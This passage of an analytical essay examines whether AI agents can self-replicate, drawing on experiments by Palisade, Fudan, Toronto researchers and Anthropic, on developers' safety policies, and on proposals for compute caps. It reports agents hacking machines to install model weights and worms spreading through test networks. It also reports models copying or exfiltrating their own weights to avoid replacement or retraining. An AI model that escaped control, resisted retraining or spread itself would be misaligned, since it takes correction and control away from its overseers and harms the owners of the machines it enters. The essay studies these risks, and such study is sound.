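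Many network security professionals think the alarm rests on unrealistic tests. Jamieson O'Reilly said the target machines in Palisade's experiment were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism. He likened moving such a large model through a company's network to walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain". He also noted that malware has been copying itself for decades.

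The weights that Palisade's agents copied took up about 119 gigabytes, and the most powerful models are larger. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently feasibly self-replicate because it needs so many resources. He considered self-replication less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen passwords and other familiar threats. Vishal Misra's point about the variety of equipment on the internet supports the same conclusion, since an agent that has broken into one kind of router must find another way into a different kind.

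Anthropic's October experiments were partly an answer to the objection about size. A 26-billion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter takes up 13 gigabytes, about a ninth of what Palisade's agents moved. But Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, said in remarks reported by Global News that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make".

Small models weaken the objection about size, but so far they have other limitations. At 0.39 tokens a second, a model takes more than 40 minutes to write a thousand-token plan. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that a worm on such hardware could need days for parts of the replication process and could spread more slowly than some conventional malware. According to Banyan Hill, in the test where copies did spread through a simplified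 network, a larger model did the work and installed a smaller one on each machine, so Anthropic did not show a small model spreading by itself. Its researchers projected that small models could do this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, so this part of the dispute may not last long.

An agent could also avoid the size problem by spreading without copying model weights. The essay *personality self replicators* is about agents that send requests to a commercial model instead of controlling their own. Such an agent could spread by copying only its instructions and notes. This isn't full self-replication, and the agent depends on a company that can close its account. As open-weight models improve, though, the agent could switch to one and no longer need the company.

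The practitioners' complaint about soft targets is harder to assess, because many real networks are also poorly defended. In a 2026 discussion of AI worms, another security practitioner said that the flaws in a similar experiment were easy to exploit but not unheard of in working systems. He estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a targeted attack of medium skill for more than a few weeks, and he counted hospitals among the worst. He admitted that his view was biased, since customers often call him while they are being hacked, and his estimate concerns human attackers with money to spend. Even so, it suggests that the laboratory network is more like an ordinary hospital's than a bank's.

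This evidence also helps the sceptics. The same practitioner said that criminals already get into many networks with simple prewritten scripts. If they do, an AI worm that exploits the same weaknesses adds less than the headlines suggest. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, likewise called the threat less novel than it seems. But an AI worm would add the ability to work out a way into an unfamiliar machine without waiting for a person. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was worried by that ability and said there might be no single place to shut such a worm down.

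How useful this ability is depends on the defenders. The 2026 writer expected them to test their systems with the best available models and repair whatever those models could break into, leaving few openings for a worm running a weaker model. That is plausible for large software companies and banks, but doubtful for organisations that still run Windows XP and rarely use the free or cheap tools that would find their worst flaws. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a middle position, saying that nobody yet knew how likely AI models were to spread autonomously, only that the chance was neither zero nor a certainty (Geo News, 2026).

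### What the view predicts

The writer who revived Ngo's argument in 2026 also predicted that rogue agents would never control more than 1% of the compute used for running AI, and would not advance the abilities of the best models. Rogue agents could still be a large nuisance within that limit, since 1% of a very large amount of hardware could support a great many of them. If they held a larger share, or trained a model as good as the laboratories' own, that would be strong evidence against the view that they would stay marginal.

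Other predictions could be proved wrong sooner. If the economic argument is right, an agent that pays market rent and does only legal work should not be able to support itself for long once companies offer the same service. An agent that supported itself this way for a year, and saved enough to pay for copies, would be strong evidence against the argument. If the practitioners are right, agents that succeed against deliberately weakened machines should do much worse against networks that people monitor and repair. Similar success rates on both would mean that weakening the test machines had made little difference.

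The best evidence would be what happened after a first outbreak. If this view is right, the rogue population should shrink or level off at a low number as defenders repair the weaknesses it used. Repeated recoveries would support Segerie's view instead, especially if defenders were widely using better models than the agents had. Nobody has yet found a lasting rogue population, but that is weak evidence either way, because Segerie did not expect one until agents could support themselves and adapt.

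## The view that replication is a warning sign, not a catastrophe

On this view, the ability to replicate matters mainly as evidence of what else a model, or its successor, can do. A model that can rent a server, install software on it, fix what breaks and earn enough to pay the bill can probably carry out many other long tasks without supervision, and some of those are more dangerous than replication. Someone who expects rogue agents to do little harm may therefore still want to know when they become possible.

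Richard Ngo, who expected rogue agents to fall behind the laboratories, thought the tests had always been meant to provide a warning sign. In his reply to Segerie, he wrote that researchers had introduced autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly correlated with worse dangers but was more concrete and easier to measure. People then lost sight of the distinction between the benchmark and those dangers. "Paul", probably Paul Christiano, whose research centre ran the first tests, told Ngo that he regretted how far people had come to treat replication as a threat in its own right.

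This is a second-hand report of one person's regret, and the early researchers also had the threat in mind. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in 2023 that systems capable of ARA could have far-reaching and hard-to-predict consequences, and that measuring the ability might help people decide on security and monitoring.

Researchers had good reason to want such a measure. Ngo worried more about AI models subverting important institutions, which nobody can safely test. A replication test has a clear result, because the copy either runs or doesn't. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palisade Research experiment in which a run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The researchers also recorded eight intermediate steps to see how far failed attempts got.

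Replication tests also revealed a weakness that ordinary exams did not. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, its model GPT-4o solved 95% of the company's coding interview questions when given 100 tries at each. It managed some of the steps in the replication trials but completed none of the 100. It could write code but couldn't reliably complete the kind of long task that most of the feared scenarios would require.

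### Replication in the companies' safety rules

The large AI developers publish rules that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. Replication has become less important in these rules since 2023.

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Air and colleagues, autonomous replication was at first a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards on a model's weights and use. A later Anthropic report, quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, set a "yellow line" for autonomy using five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. To reach it, a model had to succeed half the time overall and at least once in ten attempts on each task. A complaint in the same discussion was that the policy used the phrase "warning sign evaluations" where it should have defined the ASL-3 threshold. Even then, it was unclear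 whether the tests measured the danger or a precursor to it.

In October 2024 Anthropic reclassified replication as a "checkpoint", which calls for a closer look but does not by itself require ASL-3. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the new version for omitting the risk of models copying themselves out of the company's computers, apart from a note in parentheses that replication might deserve attention. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's (2026) summaries of three smaller revisions since then, up to version 3.3 in May, do not mention replication.

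OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split an earlier category called model autonomy, which had covered replication, into three. AI self-improvement became a "tracked" category, with thresholds that require safeguards. Replication and long-range autonomy became "research" categories, which OpenAI studies but which have no thresholds. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI considered its account of how replication would cause harm not developed enough to qualify.

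OpenAI also defined the category narrowly. To count as ARA, an agent must be able to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without using abilities from any tracked category. Amodei's persistent botnet would do enough damage to qualify, but it would do so by hacking, so OpenAI would count it under cybersecurity to avoid counting one danger twice. The harm threshold also makes the ARA category a poor source of early warnings, because an agent that merely copies itself doesn't meet it.

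Experts disagreed about whether the update took replication more or less seriously. Fortune (2025) reported that several praised its stronger emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication, while Air and colleagues noted that replication no longer determined whether OpenAI could release a model. Both are right, since OpenAI named replication separately and promised research on it but stopped making releases depend on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought that defending only against threats one can describe in detail was doomed, particularly for autonomous replication. His objection is strong if replication is a warning sign, because warning signs are most useful while people are still unsure how the harm would happen.

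Part of the idea reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. It has three tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Top-tier abilities include acquiring resources and expanding capacity despite active countermeasures. But a model reaches that tier only when it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, so the ability is a sign of extreme danger rather than an early warning of it.

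OpenAI's rules may change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was replacing the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. People could lose that ability over a copy running on a stranger's computer, but the company's concern is broader than copying.

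Developers have meanwhile paid more attention to AI that does AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose policies cover autonomous AI improvement. OpenAI uses this ability as a warning sign. A model reaches its lower threshold when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. The threshold is meant to ensure that security is ready before models can improve themselves without people.

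This history fits Ngo's account. If replication was a stand-in for more dangerous abilities, it made sense to drop it once developers could test for those abilities directly. A less flattering explanation is that developers dropped it because their models were about to pass replication tests. Anthropic removed replication from its thresholds the same month it released Claude Opus 4.6, which later replicated in 81% of the Palisade runs it did not refuse. The timing is awkward but doesn't establish a motive, since Anthropic had begun to demote replication 16 months earlier, when models were much worse at it.

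### Bodies that kept replication as a red line

A red line is an act or ability that everyone agrees to forbid. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing under the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers, including Segerie's centre in Paris, gave autonomous self-replication as an example.

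China's government also treats replication as a risk to prepare for rather than something to forbid outright. HotNews' *China a făcut deja pregătiri inițiale pentru scenariul scăpării AI*, a Romanian article based on Reuters reporting, describes the AI safety framework that China's internet regulator oversaw in September 2024. The framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources on its own, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. A longer version published a year later included a principle of preventing loss of control. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the regulator asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and correcting misbehaviour by agents.

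A red line can be justified if people consider the forbidden thing bad in itself or easy to recognise and prohibit, even if it doesn't predict anything else. Replication is unusually easy to recognise, which may explain why it has lasted longer in international statements than in company rules. However, the scientists in Beijing wanted to forbid the ability to replicate as well as the act. Their rule would require a developer to withhold a model that could copy itself but never had, and it is hard to enforce once such models are available to download.

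HotNews describes a scenario from the 2025 Chinese framework in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence and only then acquires resources, replicates and seeks power. If events happen in that order, replication will come too late to serve as a warning, because the danger will already have arrived.

### What a useful warning sign needs

To be useful, a warning sign has to come early enough for people to act before the danger arrives. It must not give too many false alarms, and people need to have agreed on what to do when they see it.

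Whether replication comes before the danger depends on whether one means simple copying or full ARA. Palisade's agents copied themselves between machines in tests published in May 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Simple copying therefore came about four months earlier. Full ARA had not appeared outside the laboratory by then, so it would have come too late to warn of dangerous hacking ability.

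The time available to act may also be short. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests should give warning while models were still a factor of six in scale below the dangerous level. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that buffer would last about nine months. In a 2024 revision, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Air and colleagues found that Anthropic's November 2025 model succeeded in 16% of runs and its February 2026 model in 81%, which suggests how much can change in three months. A company could tighten its security in that time, but governments could hardly negotiate a treaty.

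False alarms are harder to judge, because they depend on how well replication tracks other abilities. Palisade's results give some reason to doubt that it does, since the scores don't rank the models by general ability very well. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters succeeded 33% of the time, as often as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and more often than a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-5.1 never succeeded in 85 runs. The comparison is rough, though, because the open-weight models handed the copying to a second agent while the commercial models did everything in one session. Within each company's series, the latest model was also clearly the best, so replication may be a better measure of progress over time than of differences between developers.

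Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that models capable of serious harm are two years away. An easy replication test might give a positive result in 90% of the cases where they are that close, but also in 60% of the cases where they are not. The chance that a positive result is right is then

0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 27%

That is only slightly more than people believed before the test. A harder test, in which the agent has to break into defended machines and earn enough money to keep running, might be positive in 60% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the others. A positive result would be right 75% of the time, but the test would miss 40% of the dangerous cases. Hard tests are more reliable than easy ones, whose early warnings are often wrong, but they may give little or no warning.

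Replication most clearly lacks an agreed response. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI planned to respond by making ARA a tracked category, so proper monitoring would begin only after the warning sign appeared. The company's September 2026 proposal for international standards concentrates on AI that improves AI. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the proposal includes shared measurements and human-oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review. But OpenAI does not intend the standards as a system for licensing or approving models, and each government would decide whether to adopt them.

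A warning sign also helps only if people learn about it. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. In one case, its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki, and officials who knew chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has since promised regular reports, but if a warning system relied on them, the developer would still decide what counts as a warning.

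### When an open-weight model is the first to replicate

If the first model to replicate reliably is open-weight, thousands of people may have downloaded it before anyone tests it. This has already happened with easier tests. The Qwen models that copied themselves for Palisade were all available to download, although the machines they broke into were poorly defended. An older Qwen model had copied itself in an experiment published in 2025, in which researchers gave it direct access to the target.

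The warning comes too late if the released model is itself the danger, as Segerie feared, but it is still useful if the danger lies in more capable models that developers have yet to train. In that case, the rogue agents would be a nuisance, and people could use the time before those models arrive to slow or secure their development.

That reply assumes the released model won't become much more dangerous by itself. People can fine-tune it and give it better tools, so OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. Testing before release would help, because a developer that found a model could replicate could keep the weights private. Results from closed models could also give early warning of what open ones will soon do, but the time between the two may be short. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and by early May Palisade had measured the same success rate in an open-weight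 model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip.

### A standing cap and a triggered cap

A standing cap on training compute would apply from the day the treaty came into force. Countries would agree on a triggered cap in advance, but it would take effect only when a model passed a specified replication test. Both caps might set the same limit, but they need different justifications.

Replication justifies a standing cap only if rogue agents would do grave harm. On the warning-sign view, they wouldn't, so anyone who holds that view should reject the argument. They might still want a standing cap for another reason, such as fear of automated AI research. If a sudden leap might make AI dangerous without warning, that is also a reason to act now, but it is separate from replication.

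A cap triggered by replication fits this view much better than a standing cap. On this view, replication is evidence of how far AI has come, and it bears on the large models that laboratories would train next, which a compute cap can stop. Critics can fairly object that small replicating models would slip under a standing cap, but this matters less for a triggered cap, which doesn't need to catch the model that set it off. People would keep whatever benefits larger models bring until the cap took effect, though inspectors would need to be in place beforehand.

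OpenAI's rules for tracked categories show, on the scale of one company, how a fixed threshold can trigger a fast and expensive response. When a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to Constantin, it paused work on Astra and some of its other training, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also required new monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs.

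The same case shows the weakness of leaving the trigger to the developer. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the rules when Astra reached that level. OpenAI itself judged when the threshold had been crossed and which safeguards were enough. The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. An international trigger would need outside testers, a limit that takes effect without new negotiations, and a stated condition for lifting it.

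The treaty would also need a precise test for when the cap takes effect. If it had required only that a model break into a weakly protected machine and install a working copy of itself, the cap would have taken effect in May 2026. If it required agents to support themselves for months on defended networks, the cap might never take effect, or might do so only after worse things had happened. Governments could instead respond in stages. Once a model passed the easy test, outside testing could become compulsory before anyone published the weights of a more capable model. The cap would take effect only once agents succeeded against defended systems. Governments could then tolerate some false alarms at the first stage, because compulsory testing is much less drastic than a halt to large training runs.

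## Whether today's agents can copy themselves

The three views differ about what would happen after an agent put a working copy of itself on another machine. To do that, the agent has to find a computer with enough memory, get into it, copy the weights there, start the model and pass on its instructions. In every experiment so far, researchers did some of this for the agent, so a success rate means little without knowing which steps the agent did itself. In the early tests, agents had free use of the target machine. In later tests they had to break in, and in two from 2026 they also had to look for targets, on small networks where every machine was easy to enter.

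### Copying onto an open machine

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first widely reported tests. They connected a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta and a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to software for running commands, then told each to make a separate working copy of itself. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten. Ten trials per model are too few to show that Alibaba's was better, because the 95% confidence intervals (24% to 76% for Meta's, 60% to 98% for Alibaba's) overlap.

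Nobody had given the models a list of steps. They worked out how their own software ran, made a plan and dealt with problems, for instance by stopping programs that conflicted with the copy or by restarting the machine. Still, this is routine work for a system administrator, and the researchers had supplied the hardware and had not tried to stop the models from copying themselves.

In a larger 2025 study, the Fudan team tested 32 AI systems in much the same way and found that 11 could copy themselves. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters, and larger models tended to succeed more often. Air and colleagues report that one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time with direct access to its target. Its weights were public, so by early 2025 anyone could download a model able to copy itself onto a machine it already had access to.

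The UK AI Security Institute took a different approach with RepliBench. It broke replication into small tasks, sorted them into 20 families across its four domains, and scored them separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score is "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. If an agent completes a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

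pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A pass@10 of 50% therefore requires a *p* of only about 6.7%, so an agent can score 50% even if it fails 14 out of 15 attempts. Ten attempts may be reasonable for installing software, where a failure usually only wastes time, but they are too many for stealing a developer's weights, because a failed theft may alert somebody.

Scores on separate tasks also can't show whether an agent could do everything in one run. In a later result reported by Air and colleagues, the institute's measurements of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. That is fast progress, but if the 60% comes from separate tasks like RepliBench's, it doesn't mean an agent would replicate from start to finish six times in ten.

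### Breaking in first

Palisade's experiment combined the steps in a single run. The agent started on one machine and had to take over another, which ran a website with a security flaw. Then it had to put a model's weights, the software and the prompt on that second machine and get the model to answer requests.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, or 81%, and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36, or 33%. Opus 4, which Anthropic released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only two of 36, or 6%. None of these models copied itself, because a closed model has no access to its own weights. Palisade instead had them install the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, so the 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 can install a model on a computer it has broken into. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves in the strict sense. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, copied its own weights in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%.

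Those percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in 15% of all its runs, while Opus 4.6 refused in four of 40. Leaving out refusals is right for a test of capability, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune until they stop refusing. The Qwen models often stopped refusing when the researchers just reworded the request. The rates are also rough because there were so few runs, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is about 20% to 50%.

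Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got, which is more informative than the final percentages.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Took over the machine | Put the weights on it | Started the model | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
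| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

All three Claude models took over the target almost every time, so the rise from 6% to 81% came entirely from better installation. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights, while Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but then couldn't get the model to respond. Palisade had made the break-in easy. The prompt named the target, and each website had a single simple flaw and no defences. Each website also stored a password for the underlying machine where an intruder could read it, which real websites rarely do. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about installing models than about hacking.

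Air and colleagues attribute most failures in the installation stage to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of context (the amount of text a model can work with at once), rather than to limits on capability. Outside a test, the copy would fail either way, but better software around the model can fix problems of this kind.

Even if an agent copies itself once, its copy may not be able to do the same. To test this, Palisade saved each successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and had it try to copy itself to a new target with a different vulnerability. The model succeeded in 19% of runs on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% across two alternative third targets. Without restarting from saved successes, it would complete all three steps in about one in a thousand attempts (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). Success therefore becomes much less likely as the number of steps grows, although a real agent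 could improve its chances by retrying after a failure, which this calculation leaves out.

Palisade also ran one chain without pausing to save anything. It launched Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, then to Finland and India, and each copy started the next without human help. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it. They had rented all four machines, equipped each with a suitable chip, and configured each so that the target's name led to the next machine. The run shows that a model can copy itself repeatedly without human help, but it doesn't give a success rate. At a 33% success rate per hop, a three-hop chain would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

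In a minority of successful runs, the agents downloaded the model's public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from their own machine, which nobody had suggested. Opus 4.6 did this most often. Downloading the weights weakens the objection that an intruder would have to transfer 100 gigabytes through a company's network from one victim to the next. However, a very large download is also conspicuous, and the agent then depends on a public site.

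### Finding the next machine

A month after Palisade's paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of an agent that had to find its own targets. The team, mainly from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge, released the agent, a worm, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, a mix of Linux and Windows computers and simulated smart devices such as a company might own. The worm had no information about the network in advance, so it had to explore it, choose targets, work out how to enter each one and install a copy there. It used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, for its reasoning.

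Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, on a network of 33 machines. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and set up copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The paper gives the average share of machines under the worm's control as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%.

Some of these copies were incomplete. The worm installed the model on machines with a suitable chip, but on weaker machines it installed only the surrounding software, which relied on a model running elsewhere. Such a copy is useful to an attacker but has no model to direct it without that connection, so the figure of 20.4 overstates self-replication in the strict sense. The researchers also supplied the first chips used to run the worm's model, to stand in for machines captured earlier outside the network.

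The model's software helped it a great deal. Small models lose track of long tasks, repeat attempts that have already failed and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues therefore divided the attack into eight phases, and the software checked that the agent had completed one before it could start the next. The software also kept notes for the model, turned confusing error messages into plain advice, and supplied guidance from a prepared library when needed. Guan and colleagues argue that small models already reason well enough and did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information. The worm is evidence for this. If they are right, people can make a given model much better at replicating without further training, and a limit on training compute would not slow those improvements.

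Even with this help, individual agents often failed. The worm spread because its copies kept trying, returned to difficult machines and shared what they found, including stolen passwords. A low success rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring than it looks if failed attempts have no consequences, as was the case here.

Guan and colleagues also saw the worm adapt in modest ways. It broke into machines through three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them. It sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers expected that software under the agent's control might not contain it, so they put all their containment outside its reach.

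The test network was far easier to break into than a real one. Every machine had at least one weakness that the researchers had planted, and none had software to detect and stop an intruder. Guan and colleagues call this density of weaknesses artificial and say that they tested the agent's reasoning, not its ability to find rare targets. If only one machine in 50 had such a weakness, a network of 33 machines would have none about half the time.

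### Cheap devices and small models

Both Palisade and the Toronto group needed at least some machines with data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic tested whether an agent could do without such machines, examining parts of the question separately.

One experiment tested whether household hardware can run a useful model. Fifteen Android TV boxes did run one, slowly, but people had divided the model among the boxes by hand, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report on the experiments. To make even one copy of itself on such boxes, an agent would have to capture about 15 of them and keep them connected.

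Another test was whether a small model can install a model on equipment it has never seen. Zhou and Freeman report that a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model got one running on eight of nine types of hardware. According to 华尔街见闻, these included a Mac and a small computer for robotics. Qwen installed Meta's slightly smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so again the model was not copying itself.

The researchers then let agents leave notes for their successors about what had failed and what had worked. Nolan reports that the success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights. 华尔街见闻 adds that the later generations ranged from 61% to 84%, so the improvement was not steady. It also reports that letting the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger one, made no difference because the small model couldn't formulate useful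 questions. Müller and his co-authors had predicted this kind of inherited experience, although in this experiment the researchers' own software passed on the notes.

Zhou and Freeman tested whether an agent could act as a worm, copying itself from machine to machine. They built a network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, planted an agent on one of them and told it to spread. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed the sequence of steps needed to spread.

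The researchers had removed some security steps, including logins, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report. The smaller model that GLM-5.2 installed on each machine was again Llama 3.1 8B. This 2024 model almost certainly could not have continued the spread alone, since newer and larger models could not. Nor did anyone test the worm on the real TV boxes. It spread through imitation devices, and people had installed the model that ran on the TV boxes. Anthropic stressed that it had not demonstrated a rogue system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

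Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. They think small models that spread by copying their own weights might follow soon after, but give no firm date.

Palisade's experiment independently supports this pace of improvement. It tested two successive Qwen models, each with 35 billion parameters. The older model took over the target in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy, while the newer one took over the target in 81% and produced a working copy in 13%. The forecast is weakest in assuming that general improvement will lead to reliable replication. GLM-5.2 may have succeeded because it can stay on course through a long task, an ability that small models could acquire more slowly than the skills most tests measure. However, better software helped the Toronto worm's single-chip model complete the whole sequence, which suggests that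 small models might replicate reliably without waiting for the next generation. A fair test of the forecast would be whether a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete the eight-machine trial while installing itself.

### When an agent cannot reach its weights

Closed models such as Opus 4.6 are the best at installing a model on an unfamiliar machine, but to copy themselves they would first have to steal their own weights. No experiment described here included a real theft from a developer's computers, though RepliBench tested parts of such a theft in simplified form.

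In principle an agent could avoid the theft by training a successor. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested this route with tiny language models of up to about 1.2 million parameters. Each model produced a program that, when run, trained a new model to produce the same program. The scheme worked for three generations, and in each, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring programs were exact copies. The rest contained errors, all of them fatal.

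Hintze also asked larger models to write such a program from scratch. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with between 14 and 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that he ran on his own hardware did. But a replicator that can only replicate is no threat. When Hintze had a real language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, train its offspring on its own output, the offspring learned the program almost perfectly but only part of the parent's knowledge. The training took billions of tokens and days of computing. He concluded that large models can't yet reproduce this way with a reasonable amount of computing.

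This is incidentally the one form of replication that a training-compute cap would restrict, since every offspring needs a training run.

### Whether agents copy themselves unasked

In all the experiments above, people told the agents to replicate. To study whether a model would copy itself without being told to, researchers have given it a reason and an opportunity to do so.

Fudan's early study is often cited as an example of AI self-preservation because one of its two scenarios involved a threatened shutdown. According to BGR, the researchers had set up the model to notice the threat and respond by replicating. The result shows that the model could copy itself when instructed to, but it isn't evidence that the model wanted to survive.

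Air and colleagues summarise three other studies that gave no such instruction. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues put agents under operational pressure and gave them access to a Kubernetes cluster, a system that starts and stops programs across a pool of computers. More than half of the models tried to replicate. But starting extra copies of a program is normal in such a system, so the result may be better evidence that agents overuse the tools at hand than that they want to escape. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them.

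Greenblatt and colleagues had the clearest comparison. They trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the setup, compared with 0.5% without those documents. The experiment shows that a model's beliefs about its situation can make it try to escape, but not how often a deployed model would come to hold such beliefs.

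Against this, the UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests through 2025, even as agents' measured ability to self-replicate rose twelvefold. It also found none in 122 later runs with internet access, although agents overstepped in other ways. These results give good reason to think that spontaneous attempts are uncommon, but a test of this size can't show that they are rare enough to ignore. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5% (a statistical rule of thumb divides three by the number of runs). Even at a rate of one in a million, far too low for any such test to detect, ten million agent sessions a day would produce about ten attempts daily, though most would presumably fail.

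Air and colleagues expect agents to become more prone to copying themselves, because developers increasingly train them to pursue long tasks, and an agent with a long task does better if it keeps running and controls more resources. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Developers also train against such behaviour, and nobody knows which pressure will prove stronger. A low propensity to self-replicate protects people only against accidents, since someone can still release an agent on purpose.

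### The steps nobody has shown

By the end of 2026 there was no reasonable doubt that agents could copy themselves under favourable conditions. A freely available model can install itself on a machine with the right chip and no defences, start the copy and have the copy do the same. Agents' ability to break into machines and search for targets is less well established, because they have done both only where researchers had planted weaknesses or removed logins.

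No experiment tested whether an agent could find suitable hardware on the open internet. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck, because few reachable servers have the chips that even a mid-sized model needs. If one server in 1,000 had them and an agent could break into one in 50 of those, only one server in 50,000 would be a usable target. An agent that spent a minute on each server would need about 35 days to find one. Nobody has measured the real search time, which could be far shorter because ordinary scanning software works much faster and cheap devices would add more targets.

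The agent in Segerie's essay rents its computers, and the evidence that today's agents can do this is even weaker. RepliBench includes obtaining resources among its separate tasks, but none of the complete runs required an agent to earn money, open a cloud account and pay the bill. An agent that could do so would not need to search for vulnerable machines.

Nor has anyone tested whether copies last. The Toronto worm ran for a week with nobody trying to remove it, and Palisade stopped its chain after less than three hours. Active defenders would make each attempt less likely to succeed and would also destroy existing copies. The experiments did not measure how many copies would be lost that way, and none of them recorded an agent replicating spontaneously outside a test.

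| Study | Model | Starting access | Success rate | Steps missing or made easy |
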